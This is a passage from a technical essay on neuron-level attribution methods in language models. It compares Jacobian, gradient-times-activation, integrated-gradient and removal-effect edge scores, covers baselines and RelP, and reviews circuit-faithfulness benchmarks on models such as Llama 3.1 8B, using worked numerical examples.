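- integrated-gradients edge = s × (average of ∂t/∂s as s rises from 0 to its actual value)
- removal effect = t − (t with s set to 0)

Consider a ReLU target with no bias and three sources. Their contributions add up to a pre-activation of 3 + 0.4 − 2.2 = 1.2, so the target's activation is also 1.2.

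| Source | Activation | Jacobian edge | Gradient times activation | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 4 | −0.55 | −2.2 | −2.2 |

Removing A would lower the pre-activation to −1.8 and turn the target off, so the target's activation would fall by 1.2. Removing C would raise the activation to 3.4. In absolute value, B has the strongest Jacobian edge, A the strongest gradient-times-activation edge, and C the largest removal effect.

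The Jacobian edge measures sensitivity. Raising B's activation by 0.1 would raise the target by 0.2, while the same change in A would raise it by only 0.01. This is useful for predicting the effect of a small change, but B is barely active on this input and accounts for little of the target's activation. Gradient times activation measures contribution, and A's contribution is by far the largest. Removing A lowers the target by less than that contribution because the target can't fall below zero.

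Besides removing an activation from a working run, we can restore it in a disrupted one. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* explains that removal shows whether the activation is necessary, while restoration shows whether it is sufficient. If a target needs two sources together, removing either one switches it off, but restoring one alone has no effect. The results are reversed if either source is enough, so removing one has no effect and restoring one brings the target back. If all three sources in the example start at zero, restoring A alone raises the target to 3, and restoring B alone raises it to 0.4. Restoring C alone has no effect, although C has the largest removal effect.

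### Moving one source or all of them

Integrated gradients can give either contributions or removal effects, depending on what moves along the path. Suppose only one source moves, from zero to its actual activation s, while the others keep their values. Write t(αs) for the target's activation when the source is at a fraction α of s. By the chain rule, the derivative of t(αs) with respect to α is s × t′(αs). Integrating from α = 0 to α = 1 gives

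∫₀¹ s t′(αs) dα = t(s) − t(0)

The left side is the integrated-gradients edge and the right side is the removal effect, so the two are equal whenever the integral is exact. For source A, the target's pre-activation along the path is −1.8 + 3α, which stays below zero until α reaches 0.6. The slope is 0 for the first 60 per cent of the path and 0.1 for the rest, so it averages 0.04 and the integrated-gradients edge is 30 × 0.04 = 1.2.

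Integration is rarely worth using to find the effect of removing one neuron. A single run with the source set to zero gives its effect on every target, while the integral needs several runs, each with a backward pass for every target. Integration saves computation only when the same runs can be used for many sources. For example, *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) used it to estimate how removing each of many learned features would change the activation of one later feature.

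If one backward pass scores many sources, however, they usually all move together. When A, B and C rise from zero in proportion, the target's pre-activation is 1.2α. It is positive all the way, so the slopes never change and the edges are 3, 0.4 and −2.2. These add up to the target's activation, as the same theorem requires:

Σ (edges) = t(all sources at their actual values) − t(all sources at zero)

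The removal effects add up to −0.6 instead.

In this example, moving all the sources gives the same edges as gradient times activation, but a bias would change that. With a bias of −0.6, the target would have an activation of 0.6 and be on for only the second half of the path. Integrated gradients would give 1.5, 0.2 and −1.1, which add up to 0.6. Gradient times activation would still give 3, 0.4 and −2.2, and their sum would exceed the activation by the size of the bias.

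Gradient times activation can also overestimate a source's contribution or miss it, as it does with a saturated attention head. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) describes both errors. For example, if a unit's output equals its input up to a cap of 1, the gradient at an input of 2 is zero, so gradient times activation is also zero. Averaging the gradient from 0 to 2 and multiplying by 2 gives the correct value of 1.

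Contributions can also predict the effect of removing several sources together better than removal effects do. Removing A and C leaves a pre-activation of 0.4, so the target falls by 0.8. Their contributions add up to exactly this amount (3 − 2.2 = 0.8), whereas their removal effects add up to −1.0, which wrongly predicts that the target will rise. But contributions are reliable only while the target stays above its threshold. Removing A and B switches the target off, which lowers it by 1.2, but their contributions predict a fall of 3.4.

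Three numbers cannot describe all eight combinations of present and absent sources. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that a complete causal account of n components needs 2ⁿ runs. It also cites a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which shows that any additive and linear attribution method, including integrated gradients, can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes. A method is linear if its attributions for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of its attributions for each function.

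### Which integrated gradients?

Researchers use several methods under this name. They differ in what they move and how they combine the gradients.

Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced conductance, which moves the network's input from a baseline to its actual value. The neurons then follow their own, possibly uneven, paths. The original formula summed over all input features, and computing it required custom gradient operators that scaled poorly. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that it simplifies to

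conductance ≈ Σₖ (gradient with respect to the neuron at step k) × (change in the neuron during step k)

The proof uses the chain rule to combine the effects of all the input features on the neuron into one quantity, the neuron's rate of change along the path.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, also interpolate the input token embeddings, but average the gradients before multiplying by the neuron's total change in activation. Arora and colleagues call this a misspecified path integral, though a reasonable approximation to conductance if the neuron's activation changes at a fairly constant rate along the path.

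*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) interpolates the internal activations directly instead of the input, so each activation moves at a constant rate.

It matters whether a source changes unevenly along the input path. Suppose the source stays at 0 for the first half of the path and then rises steadily to 1. The target equals the source up to 0.5 and stays at 0.5 beyond that, so the source raises the target by 0.5.

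| Method | Calculation | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance | Slope of 1 while the source moves from 0 to 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Interpolating inputs | Slope of 1 for 75 per cent of the input path, times a total change of 1 | 0.75 |
| Interpolating activations | Slope of 1 for half of the activation path, times a total change of 1 | 0.50 |

Interpolating inputs gives too large an edge because it counts gradients from the first half of the path, when the source isn't moving.

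*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, notes that interpolating inputs requires only one set of runs, while interpolating activations requires a separate set for each layer. With 10 steps and 32 layers, interpolating inputs takes 10 runs instead of 320. Hanna and colleagues report that the two methods perform about equally well in their tests.

Marks and colleagues reduce the computation by processing nodes in parallel when none depends on another. If the parallel runs move all these nodes at once, the results measure each node's contribution along a joint path rather than the effect of removing it alone. In the example with three sources, A's edge would be 3 instead of 1.2.

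The distinction also matters for Arora and colleagues' comparison of edge scores. Their formula for the integrated-gradients edge scales only the source's activation, which would approximate the effect of removal. But they label the version they tested as input interpolation and cite Hanna and colleagues for it, so their results don't clearly show how well removal effects would have performed.

### Errors from too few steps

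In practice, a sum over a few points replaces the integral. With a single point, the result depends on which end of the path the method uses. For source A, where the correct edge is 1.2, the gradient at the actual activation gives 3 and the gradient at zero gives 0.

Hanna and colleagues use five points, which include the actual input but not the baseline. Marks and colleagues use ten, which include the baseline but not the actual value. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) takes the gradient at the middle of each step. With T steps, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/T², compared with 1/T for points at the ends of the steps. The computation takes no longer.

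For a SiLU target whose pre-activation rises from 0 to 2, the exact change in output is 1.762. Integrating the gradient numerically over ten equal steps gives 1.819 when the gradient is evaluated at the upper end of each step, which is about 3 per cent too high. Evaluating it at the midpoints instead gives an error of less than 0.001.

The faster rate requires a smooth function, but ReLU's slope jumps at zero. For source A, four steps give 1.5 with either rule, because half of the points fall where the target is active.

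Using more integration steps doesn't always help, because a score can be computed accurately and still measure the wrong quantity. Shrikumar and colleagues used conductance to predict the effect of removing a tenth of the neurons in a layer of a small image classifier. The average error was 457.9 with 10 steps and 458.5 with 100. They note that the scores for a whole layer add up to the effect of removing all its neurons, but the scores for a subset don't add up to the effect of removing that subset.

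A single gradient is enough if the target is nearly linear between the baseline and the actual value. Nanda found this approximation good for the outputs of attention heads but bad for the whole residual stream, where the change is much larger. A single neuron is usually a small part of the stream, but the approximation can still fail if the target is close to a bend in its activation function. Removing source B or C doesn't move the target across its threshold, so one gradient gives their removal effects exactly.

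As a compromise, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes scoring every attention head with one gradient, flagging the estimates that seem unreliable, and adding a second-order correction only to those. The correction accounts for how the slope changes near the point where the method takes the gradient, so it could help with a smooth target such as a SiLU neuron. But ReLU's slope is constant on either side of zero, so the correction would leave A's edge at 3.

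### From the target to the output

All of these scores describe the source's effect on the target, but a graph of a model's behaviour also needs to show whether the target matters to the output. The attribution flow of Arora and colleagues combines the two:

flow(s → t) = (edge from s to t / t) × (t's attribution to the output)

The first factor is the source's share of the target. The second is the target's activation times the gradient of an output measure m, such as the difference between the scores of two possible next tokens. For gradient-based edges, t cancels, which leaves

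flow(s → t) = s × ∂t/∂s × ∂m/∂t

If each unit of the target's activation lowers m by 0.5, the target's attribution to the output is 1.2 × (−0.5) = −0.6. The flows from A, B and C are −1.5, −0.2 and +1.1, which add up to −0.6. The flow from C is positive because C inhibits a neuron that lowers the output.

The division also handles negative activations, which are common in gated neurons. If a target's activation is −2 and a source contributes −1 to it, the source's share is +0.5, so its flow has the same sign as the target's attribution.

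The same product appears in conductance. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes the flow from one input through one internal neuron as an integral of these derivatives along the path. Calculating this flow for every neuron in a layer could take a lot of computation. The paper suggests this is because standard software is built to find the gradient of one output with respect to many inputs, not the reverse.

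Attribution flow depends on the choice of output measure. An edge into a neuron that doesn't affect the measure has no flow, however strongly the source drives that neuron. Some measures also don't work with a single gradient. Hanna and colleagues give the example of Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far an altered model's predictions are from the original ones. On the unaltered run, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero. Using gradients at interpolated inputs avoids this problem because those gradients aren't zero.

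### A neuron's scale is arbitrary

Attribution flow has another advantage, which follows from the formula for a gated neuron's activation, h = SiLU(g) × u, rather than from an experiment. If we multiply the up-projection weights by any nonzero number c and divide the output vector o by c, the activation becomes ch, but its product with the output vector stays the same, so the model computes the same function.

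Rescaling the source by a factor of c changes its activation to cs and the slope to (∂t/∂s)/c, while the target stays the same. The product of activation and slope therefore doesn't change. Rescaling the target instead multiplies both t and its slope with respect to the source by c, but divides the output gradient ∂m/∂t by c, so the attribution flow doesn't change.

| Edge score | Source rescaled by c | Target rescaled by c |
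|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | Divided by c | Multiplied by c |
| Gradient times activation | Unchanged | Multiplied by c |
| Integrated gradients | Unchanged | Multiplied by c |
| Removal effect | Unchanged | Multiplied by c |
| Attribution flow | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Suppose source A is a gated neuron and c is 0.01. Its activation falls from 30 to 0.3 and its Jacobian edge rises from 0.1 to 10, which moves A from last to first when sources are ranked by Jacobian edge. Its contribution is still 3. A negative c reverses the sign of the Jacobian edge, so whether the edge is labeled "excitatory" or "inhibitory" can depend on the arbitrary choice of c.

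ReLU neurons allow the same change if c is positive and also multiplies the bias. GELU neurons don't, because GELU's output isn't proportional to its input. Training may favour some scales over others. For example, a penalty on squared weights is smallest when a gated neuron's up-projection and output vectors have the same length, but this comes from the training method, not the function the model computes.

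A target's scale affects gradient-times-activation comparisons across a graph, but not between sources of the same target. If a researcher keeps every edge above a fixed threshold, rescaling a target by 10 could add many of its incoming edges to the graph without changing the model's behaviour. Dividing each edge by its target's activation, or using attribution flow, avoids this.

### What each baseline hides

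So far, removal has meant setting a source to zero. A different baseline s₀ changes what the edge measures, because the gradient then multiplies s − s₀ instead of s. The usual alternatives to zero are the neuron's average activation over a dataset and its activation on a slightly different (counterfactual) prompt.

The next table uses the same target and adds a source D, which has a slope of −0.5 and is inactive on this input. The last three columns give the slope times the difference from each baseline.

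| Source | Actual activation | Average | On the other prompt | Edge from zero | Edge from average | Edge from other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 29 | 30 | 3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −1 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 4 | −2.2 | −1.65 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

A zero baseline gives D an edge of zero because D's activation is zero, even though D usually inhibits the target and its inactivity is part of the reason the target is active now. The baseline also gives A a strong edge, although A has almost the same activation on every input. In an intervention, zero can be an unusual value for a neuron. Hanna and colleagues cite a warning from Chan and colleagues that such values can break a model even when the removed component is unimportant.

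The average baseline reveals D but almost hides A. It helps identify what is special about an input, but not everything the target depends on. The dataset used for the average also affects the result. If the next word in every prompt should be a verb, a neuron that fires equally whenever a verb is due always has its average activation, so its edges get zero weight.

A counterfactual prompt is more selective. Nanda discusses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The counterfactual prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John". Comparing the two isolates how the model tracks which name is repeated. It leaves out computations that are the same on both prompts, such as recognizing English text or predicting that the next word is a name. In the table, only B differs between the prompts,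 so only B has an edge.

*Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that gradient methods of this kind need a counterfactual prompt aligned with the original. Such pairs are easy to make from a template, as with "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", but ordinary text rarely comes with them. When Marks and colleagues have only one input, they use zero as the baseline.

The scores and the test may use different baselines. In their main experiments without paired prompts, Arora and colleagues score neurons relative to zero but evaluate the resulting circuits by setting the excluded neurons to their averages. A neuron like A would score highly, yet leaving it out of the circuit would barely change the target, because the test would replace its activation of 30 with its average of 29.

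## Which edge weights best predict what interventions do?

Arora and colleagues compared three kinds of edge between neurons and found that direct edges from relevance patching (RelP) gave the most faithful circuits. Their test disables neurons rather than connections, so it provides limited evidence about individual edges. In some experiments on larger components, RelP predicts the effects of interventions far better than ordinary gradients do, while in others the two methods perform equally well.

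### Testing a circuit

To test a set of nodes or edges, researchers keep the highest-scoring ones and disable the rest. They do this in the original model. The replacement model with frozen nonlinearities supplies the scores but plays no part in the test. For neurons, Arora and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Score every neuron on a set of training prompts and keep the top k as the circuit.
2. Run the model on new prompts while holding every neuron outside the circuit at its average activation over a dataset.
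3. Record m, the score of the correct next word minus the score of the incorrect one.
4. Run the model again with the roles reversed, so that the circuit's neurons stay at their averages and all the others compute normally.
5. Repeat for other values of k.

Two ratios summarize the results:

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

completeness = [m(rest) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

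m(all) comes from the unaltered model, m(none) from the model with every neuron set to its average, m(circuit) from step 2 and m(rest) from step 4. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. Attention heads are not nodes in a neuron circuit, so they keep computing throughout, and subtracting m(none) removes what they contribute without the neurons.

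Suppose the correct verb scores 4 higher than the incorrect one in the unaltered model, and 1 higher when all neurons are set to their averages. If the circuit alone gives a difference of 3.4, its faithfulness is (3.4 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0.8. If the remaining neurons alone give 1.3, the completeness is (1.3 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0.1.

The two measures disagree most when neurons duplicate one another. If either of two neurons is enough to produce the right verb, a circuit that contains only one of them has a faithfulness of 1, the best possible. Its completeness is also 1, the worst possible, because the other neuron still produces the right verb when the circuit is disabled.

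### The test of edges between neurons

The edge experiment uses Llama 3.1 8B and the subject-verb agreement task. The prompts follow four templates, from "The parents" (which the model should continue with "are") to "The athlete that the managers like" (which needs "does"). Each template has 300 pairs of singular and plural prompts for finding circuits and 40 more for testing them.

Arora and colleagues began with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which form up to 500,000 pairs per example. They calculated the attribution flow along each candidate edge in three ways:

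- RelP with stop-gradients on the MLPs between source and target, which gives the direct effect
- RelP without those stop-gradients, which gives the total effect
- integrated gradients with ten steps

They then kept the edges with the largest flows, dropped the neurons that had lost their connections, and tested the remaining circuit. The direct RelP edges did best on both measures. With about 100,000 edges, the circuit had a faithfulness of more than 80 per cent.

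This is good evidence for using direct edges to build a circuit, but it doesn't show that direct edges are more accurate, because total effects also use up a limited number of edges faster. Suppose ten neurons form a chain in which each drives only the next. A graph of direct effects needs 9 edges to describe the chain, while a graph of total effects needs 45, because every neuron has an edge to every later one. If both graphs can keep only 45 edges, the direct graph has room for four more such chains. The total effects may all be correct, but many of them repeat information contained in the others.

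A more serious limitation is that the intervention acts on neurons rather than on individual edges. Arora and colleagues write that they evaluate edges with the same procedure as neurons, which sets neurons to their averages. Under that definition, deleting an edge changes the model only if it causes a neuron to drop out of the graph. For example, a neuron with 100 incoming edges still receives all 100 signals after 99 of those edges are deleted, provided the neurons sending them remain in the graph.

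The test therefore shows whether a method's strongest edges connect a useful set of neurons, but not whether any particular edge has the right size. In principle, roughly 1,000 edges spread evenly over the graph could keep all 1,000 neurons connected, and the circuit would then be as faithful as one with every edge. The three methods needed many more edges because their largest flows are concentrated on some of the neurons.

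The paper also describes 100,000 edges as 10 per cent of the candidates, but 1,000 neurons form only 499,500 pairs, so the share is at least 20 per cent. It is probably higher, because neurons in the same layer can't affect each other and a neuron can't affect an earlier token. Ten per cent would be right if each pair were counted in both directions, giving about a million candidates. Either way, the circuit has about 100 incoming edges per neuron on average, so it is sparse only compared with the full set.

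The rule for dropping neurons is also unclear. Under the rule in the main text, a neuron is removed if none of its incoming edges, or none of its outgoing edges, "are excluded". Read literally, this would remove the best-connected neurons. The rule in a figure caption is more sensible: a neuron is removed when it has lost all its incoming edges or all its outgoing edges.

Finally, the comparison is evidence against only one ten-step version of integrated gradients. As noted earlier, it is unclear which one, because the paper's formula and label describe different versions.

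### Scores for individual neurons

The evidence on neurons is clearer than the evidence on edges, because the neurons being scored are also the ones being intervened on. Using RelP scores, Arora and colleagues got close to perfect faithfulness and completeness on the agreement task with about 200 neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has more than two million neurons on a five-word prompt, so the circuit contains fewer than one in 10,000 of them. RelP needed one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients, and did better for almost every type of unit tested. An exception was features from sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream, which RelP did not improve.

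RelP's advantage over integrated gradients persisted with different baselines. In the main experiment, the baseline for each score was the neuron's activation on the other prompt in the pair. With a baseline of zero, RelP again needed fewer neurons. It also did better when the excluded neurons were set to zero instead of their averages during testing.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Pythia-70M, a model with less than a hundredth as many parameters, and found a smaller difference between the methods. RelP and ten-step integrated gradients were about equally faithful for circuits of learned features, while RelP was more faithful for circuits of neurons. But it took roughly 1,500 neurons to recover half of the model's performance, whereas about 100 features recovered most of it.

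The contrast between 1,500 neurons for half the behaviour and 200 for nearly all of it probably has several causes. The models differ greatly in size, and the studies may have defined a neuron differently. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues followed Marks and colleagues' procedure, and Arora and colleagues say that earlier work of this kind used the coordinates of MLP outputs, which need much larger circuits than activations do. The evaluation on Pythia also left out the first third of each circuit, because early layers mostly process particular words that may not appear in the test prompts.

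### Scores for whole layers

The largest reported improvements come from a different test. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs of prompts in which a model has to work out who receives an object. They replaced each component's output with its output on the other prompt in the pair and measured the change in the model's preference between the two names. This method, activation patching, needs a separate run for every component. They then calculated how well two estimates that take less compute, RelP and attribution patching with ordinary gradients, correlate with the measured effects.

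The table gives the correlations for five of the eight models. In each pair, the first number is for attribution patching and the second is for RelP.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.979, 0.962 | 0.753, 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.461, 0.965 | 0.740, 0.853 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501, 0.948 | 0.879, 0.903 | 0.695, 0.874 |
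| Gemma-2 2B | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.942, 0.956 | 0.391, 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471, 0.622 | 0.395, 0.569 | 0.230, 0.549 |

RelP had a higher correlation than ordinary gradients in 23 of 24 comparisons, which covered eight models and three types of component. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. The largest improvement, from 0.006 to 0.956 for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, isn't typical. In Gemma-2 2B, ordinary gradients already reached 0.910 for MLP outputs. For attention outputs, most gains across the models were a few hundredths or less.

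Qwen2-7B is the largest model in the test and the closest in size to the one in the neuron experiments. RelP still did better than attribution patching on it, but its highest correlation was 0.622, which corresponds to less than 40 per cent of the variance in the measured effects. Results from one model aren't enough to tell whether the correlation is this low because of the model's size.

Some of a method's estimates can be accurate even when their correlation with the true effects is near zero. Suppose four components have true effects of 1, 2, 3 and 10, and a method estimates them as 1, 2, 3 and 0. Three estimates are exact, but the correlation is −0.63 because the method missed the largest effect. Something similar may have happened in GPT-2, whose first MLP acts as an extension of the token embedding. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues show that ordinary gradients are particularly unreliable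 at that MLP in GPT-2 Small. Correlations also ignore scale, so a method that doubled every true effect would still have a correlation of 1.

The version of RelP in this experiment didn't freeze the attention pattern, so the improvements come from the other rules and don't show whether freezing attention helps. In GPT-2 and Pythia, which have no gates, the only changes to the gradient were the frozen normalization scale and the ratio rule. Baroni and colleagues found that removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small didn't improve attribution patching on similar prompts. These results suggest that the ratio rule matters more than the frozen scale, although the rules may work well only in combination.

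### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The result is less favourable for edges between larger components. The nodes in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) are attention heads, whole MLP blocks and the model's input. An edge is the part of one component's input that comes from another component, so the benchmark can disable a connection without disabling either component. It replaces each excluded edge's contribution with the value it takes on a counterfactual prompt.

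Arora and colleagues tested RelP on the benchmark with Llama 3.1 8B. The score is the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 as the circuit grows from none of the model's edges to all of them, so lower is better:

score = ∫₀¹ |1 − faithfulness(k)| dk

where k is the proportion of edges in the circuit. The tasks are the one about who receives an object, arithmetic, a multiple-choice task, and the easy and hard versions of a set of science questions called ARC.

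| Edge score | Recipient | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients, moving inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients, moving activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
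| Random order | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The ordinary gradient, which the benchmark calls edge attribution patching, ties with RelP. Averaging the rounded figures in the table puts it slightly ahead, at 0.080 against 0.084, but the difference is too small to mean much. Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the best method on the benchmark, with the best score on three tasks and the second-best on the other two. But it ties for first on two of those three tasks, and on ARC Easy both the ordinary gradient and one form of integrated gradients do better. Arora and colleagues also report the best of several RelP variants, while the results for the other methods come from the original benchmark paper.

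RelP's clearest win is on ARC Challenge, and its clearest loss is on ARC Easy. The two sets have the same format, so it's hard to see a general reason to prefer either method. All the gradient methods are almost perfect on the first two tasks, so those tasks can't be used to rank them.

In the table, integrated gradients averages 0.10 when it moves the inputs and 0.16 when it moves the activations, a larger gap than the one between RelP and the ordinary gradient. If the results for neurons followed the same pattern, RelP's lead in the neuron-edge experiment would depend partly on which form of integrated gradients it was compared with.

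### Learning a ranking from interventions

If the aim is to find a small set of components that preserves a behaviour, another approach is to learn the scores by repeatedly intervening on the model. *Matryoshka Attribution*, a later paper with the same first author, does this. Each training step has four parts:

1. Choose a random number k of components to keep.
2. Turn the current scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k, with larger weights for higher scores.
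3. Run the model with each component's output mixed with its output on a counterfactual prompt. A weight of 1 keeps the component's own output, and a weight of 0 replaces it completely.
4. Adjust the scores to make the model more likely to give the original answer.

Because k keeps changing, a single ranking has to work for both small and large circuits. Arora and colleagues prove that the first step of basic gradient descent is, on average, proportional to each component's integrated-gradients score minus the average score. This version of integrated gradients weights the gradient at each point t along the path by 6t(1 − t). Later steps take the gradient in a model where some components are already mostly disabled, so they can identify components that work only in combination. Integrated gradients moves all components together, so it never evaluates the model in that state.

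On the benchmark's test set, the learned rankings significantly outperformed every other method compared. For edges, their average score on the official leaderboard was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher values count as better, but a circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. Scores of 5.6 are possible only because leaving out components that favour the wrong answer can make a circuit prefer the right one much more strongly than the full model does.

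The two scores can therefore rank methods in opposite orders. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1 at every size, while another method's have a faithfulness of 0 up to half the model's size and 3 above it. The area under the curve is 1 for the first method and 1.5 for the second, which makes the second look better. The average distance from 1 is 0 for the first and 1.5 for the second, so the first method correctly ranks higher, since only its circuits reproduce the model.

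The area also depends mostly on large circuits. Arora and colleagues note that even a random ranking gets about 0.25 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it. They propose another measure, compactness, which is based on how often a circuit still ranks the correct answer above the alternative. It spaces circuit sizes logarithmically, so small circuits count for more. Integrated gradients is much more competitive on compactness. The learned ranking beat it for some types of component and was close behind for others.

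The paper extends the benchmark to individual neurons at each token in Llama 3.1 8B, where the learned ranking again had the largest area under the curve. The baselines at this level included ordinary gradients, integrated gradients and AttnLRP, but not RelP, which appears only in the experiments on attention heads and whole MLP blocks. Arora and colleagues say the learned ranking resembles those from single-component interventions, a randomized form of integrated gradients, AttnLRP and other methods that learn which components to keep, but they don't list RelP.

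AttnLRP differs from RelP mainly in attention, where it lets gradients pass through the queries and keys, so its better ranking might mean that freezing attention patterns is a weakness. Arora and colleagues found that the rankings disagreed most about MLP blocks and hardly at all about attention heads, but a change inside attention can still affect an MLP's score, because the gradient from the output to an early MLP passes through every attention block above it.

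### Why the winner changes

Predicting the effect of disabling one component is a different problem from predicting the effect of disabling almost everything. Activation patching replaces one layer's output and lets the rest of the model respond normally, while testing a 200-neuron circuit holds more than two million neurons at their averages. An earlier example showed that contributions can predict the effect of removing two sources together better than the separate removal effects do. RelP's additive scores may have the same advantage in circuit tests, but they should not have it in single-component tests, where RelP must estimate one change accurately.

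Changing a whole MLP block changes thousands of neurons and can push many later ones across their thresholds. An ordinary gradient is unlikely to predict the result if the slopes change as well, which fits its poor correlations for MLP outputs in GPT-2. Changing one neuron is a smaller step, so ordinary gradients may do better there and the choice of gradient may matter less. RelP also did well in the neuron experiments, but those changed millions of activations together rather than one neuron at a time.

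The baseline can matter more than the choice of gradient. In the benchmark results that Arora and colleagues reproduce, the ordinary gradient scores 0.08 with counterfactual activations as the baseline and 0.15 with average activations. The baseline determines the change in activation by which the gradient is multiplied, so a better gradient can't make up for the wrong baseline.

In the same results, selecting edges instead of whole components improves the average score for ordinary gradients from 0.45 to 0.08, a far larger change than any gain or loss from RelP on this benchmark. If a component needs only 5 of its 100 connections, selecting the component keeps all 100 and quickly uses up the connections the circuit is allowed. An edge method can keep only the 5 and use the rest of the allowance elsewhere.

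### Testing a single edge

None of these experiments disables one connection between two neurons and measures the effect on the target neuron. For two neurons at the same token, this test takes very little computation. The experimenter subtracts the source neuron's output from the residual stream that enters the target's MLP, but leaves it in the stream for everything else.

Suppose the source's activation changes by δ, from a to a − δ, for this target only. As before, V is the virtual weight, o is the source's output vector, r is the stream of d coordinates, and z, b and c are the target's pre-activation, bias and normalization scale. The new values are

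c′² = c² − 2δ(o · r)/d + δ²|o|²/d

z′ = [c(z − b) − δV]/c′ + b

The experimenter then applies the activation function to z′ and compares the result with the original activation. For a gated target, the experimenter uses the same new scale to compute both pre-activations, then computes the product from them. The dot product o · r is the same for every target that reads the same stream at that position, so testing thousands of pairs wouldn't require rerunning the model.

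For the earlier source that wrote (0, 4) and acted only through the scale, the formulas give c′² = 12.5 − 16 + 8 = 4.5. They correctly predict that removing the source raises the pre-activation from 0.849 to 1.414, although the frozen edge is zero. The test would also detect gated neurons like the one whose half-rule edge was zero even though removing the source lowered the neuron's activation by 1.995.

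For connections through attention, the experimenter must also choose whether to remove the source from the head's queries and keys or only from its values. Removing it only from the values tests the value path. Removing it from all three and recomputing the softmax also includes its effect on where the head attends. In the saturated head described earlier, the two interventions would give effects of 0 and 0.49, respectively, for the same source.

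Which edge weight predicts best can depend on the intervention. If the experimenter holds the normalization scales and attention patterns fixed, frozen edges predict the change in pre-activation exactly, because their formula also treats those quantities as fixed. A more informative test would let the scales and patterns change, hold only the other neurons fixed, and compare the measured changes with each edge weight's predictions across many pairs of neurons.

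## What does a whole neuron graph look like, and how far does its shape depend on the edge weights?

A complete graph for one prompt would contain millions of neurons, so every picture of such a graph shows only a small selection of them. The pictured graph's shape depends on the edge weights, but also on which output researchers choose to explain, the threshold for keeping a neuron, and which neurons or tokens they leave out.

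### The state-capitals circuit

Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas to Austin without writing down the intermediate step. Anthropic's researchers had already studied this task with transcoder features, so the neuron graph could be compared with their findings.

The tracing had three steps:

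1. Add up the five highest next-token scores. This sum is the output to explain.
2. Score every neuron's contribution to the sum with RelP and a baseline of zero, and keep those that contribute at least 0.5 per cent of it.
3. Compute the direct edges between the neurons that remain.

This left 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked 23 of them by hand, using descriptions a language model had written for each neuron, and sorted them into six groups.

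| Group | Neurons | Examples from the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mostly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | |
| Say a capital | 4 | All mention the word "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

The groups match those in the transcoder graph, even though both the model and the type of node are different. But the researchers knew which groups to look for, and they omitted 234 neurons from the picture. The labels are also imprecise, since one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston.

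The choice of output affects which neurons pass the threshold. Suppose one neuron raises the score of "Austin" by 1 and lowers the score of "Texas" by 1. If both words are among the top five, the neuron contributes zero to the sum of the five scores and drops out of the graph, even though it helps determine which of the two words scores higher. A neuron that raises all five scores by 1 contributes 5, even though it doesn't change how the five words rank against each other. Using the difference between the "Austin" and "Texas" scores as the output would reverse the ranking of these two neurons.

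The threshold is less strict than it looks. If each of the 257 neurons contributes at least 0.5 per cent, the sizes of their contributions add up to at least 128 per cent of the output. The sum can exceed 100 per cent because the neuron scores are total effects, so when an early neuron drives a later one, the same influence counts towards both scores. Negative contributions can also offset positive ones. As printed, the threshold rule keeps only positive contributions, but the paper's addition experiments include neurons with negative ones, so the code probably compares absolute values.

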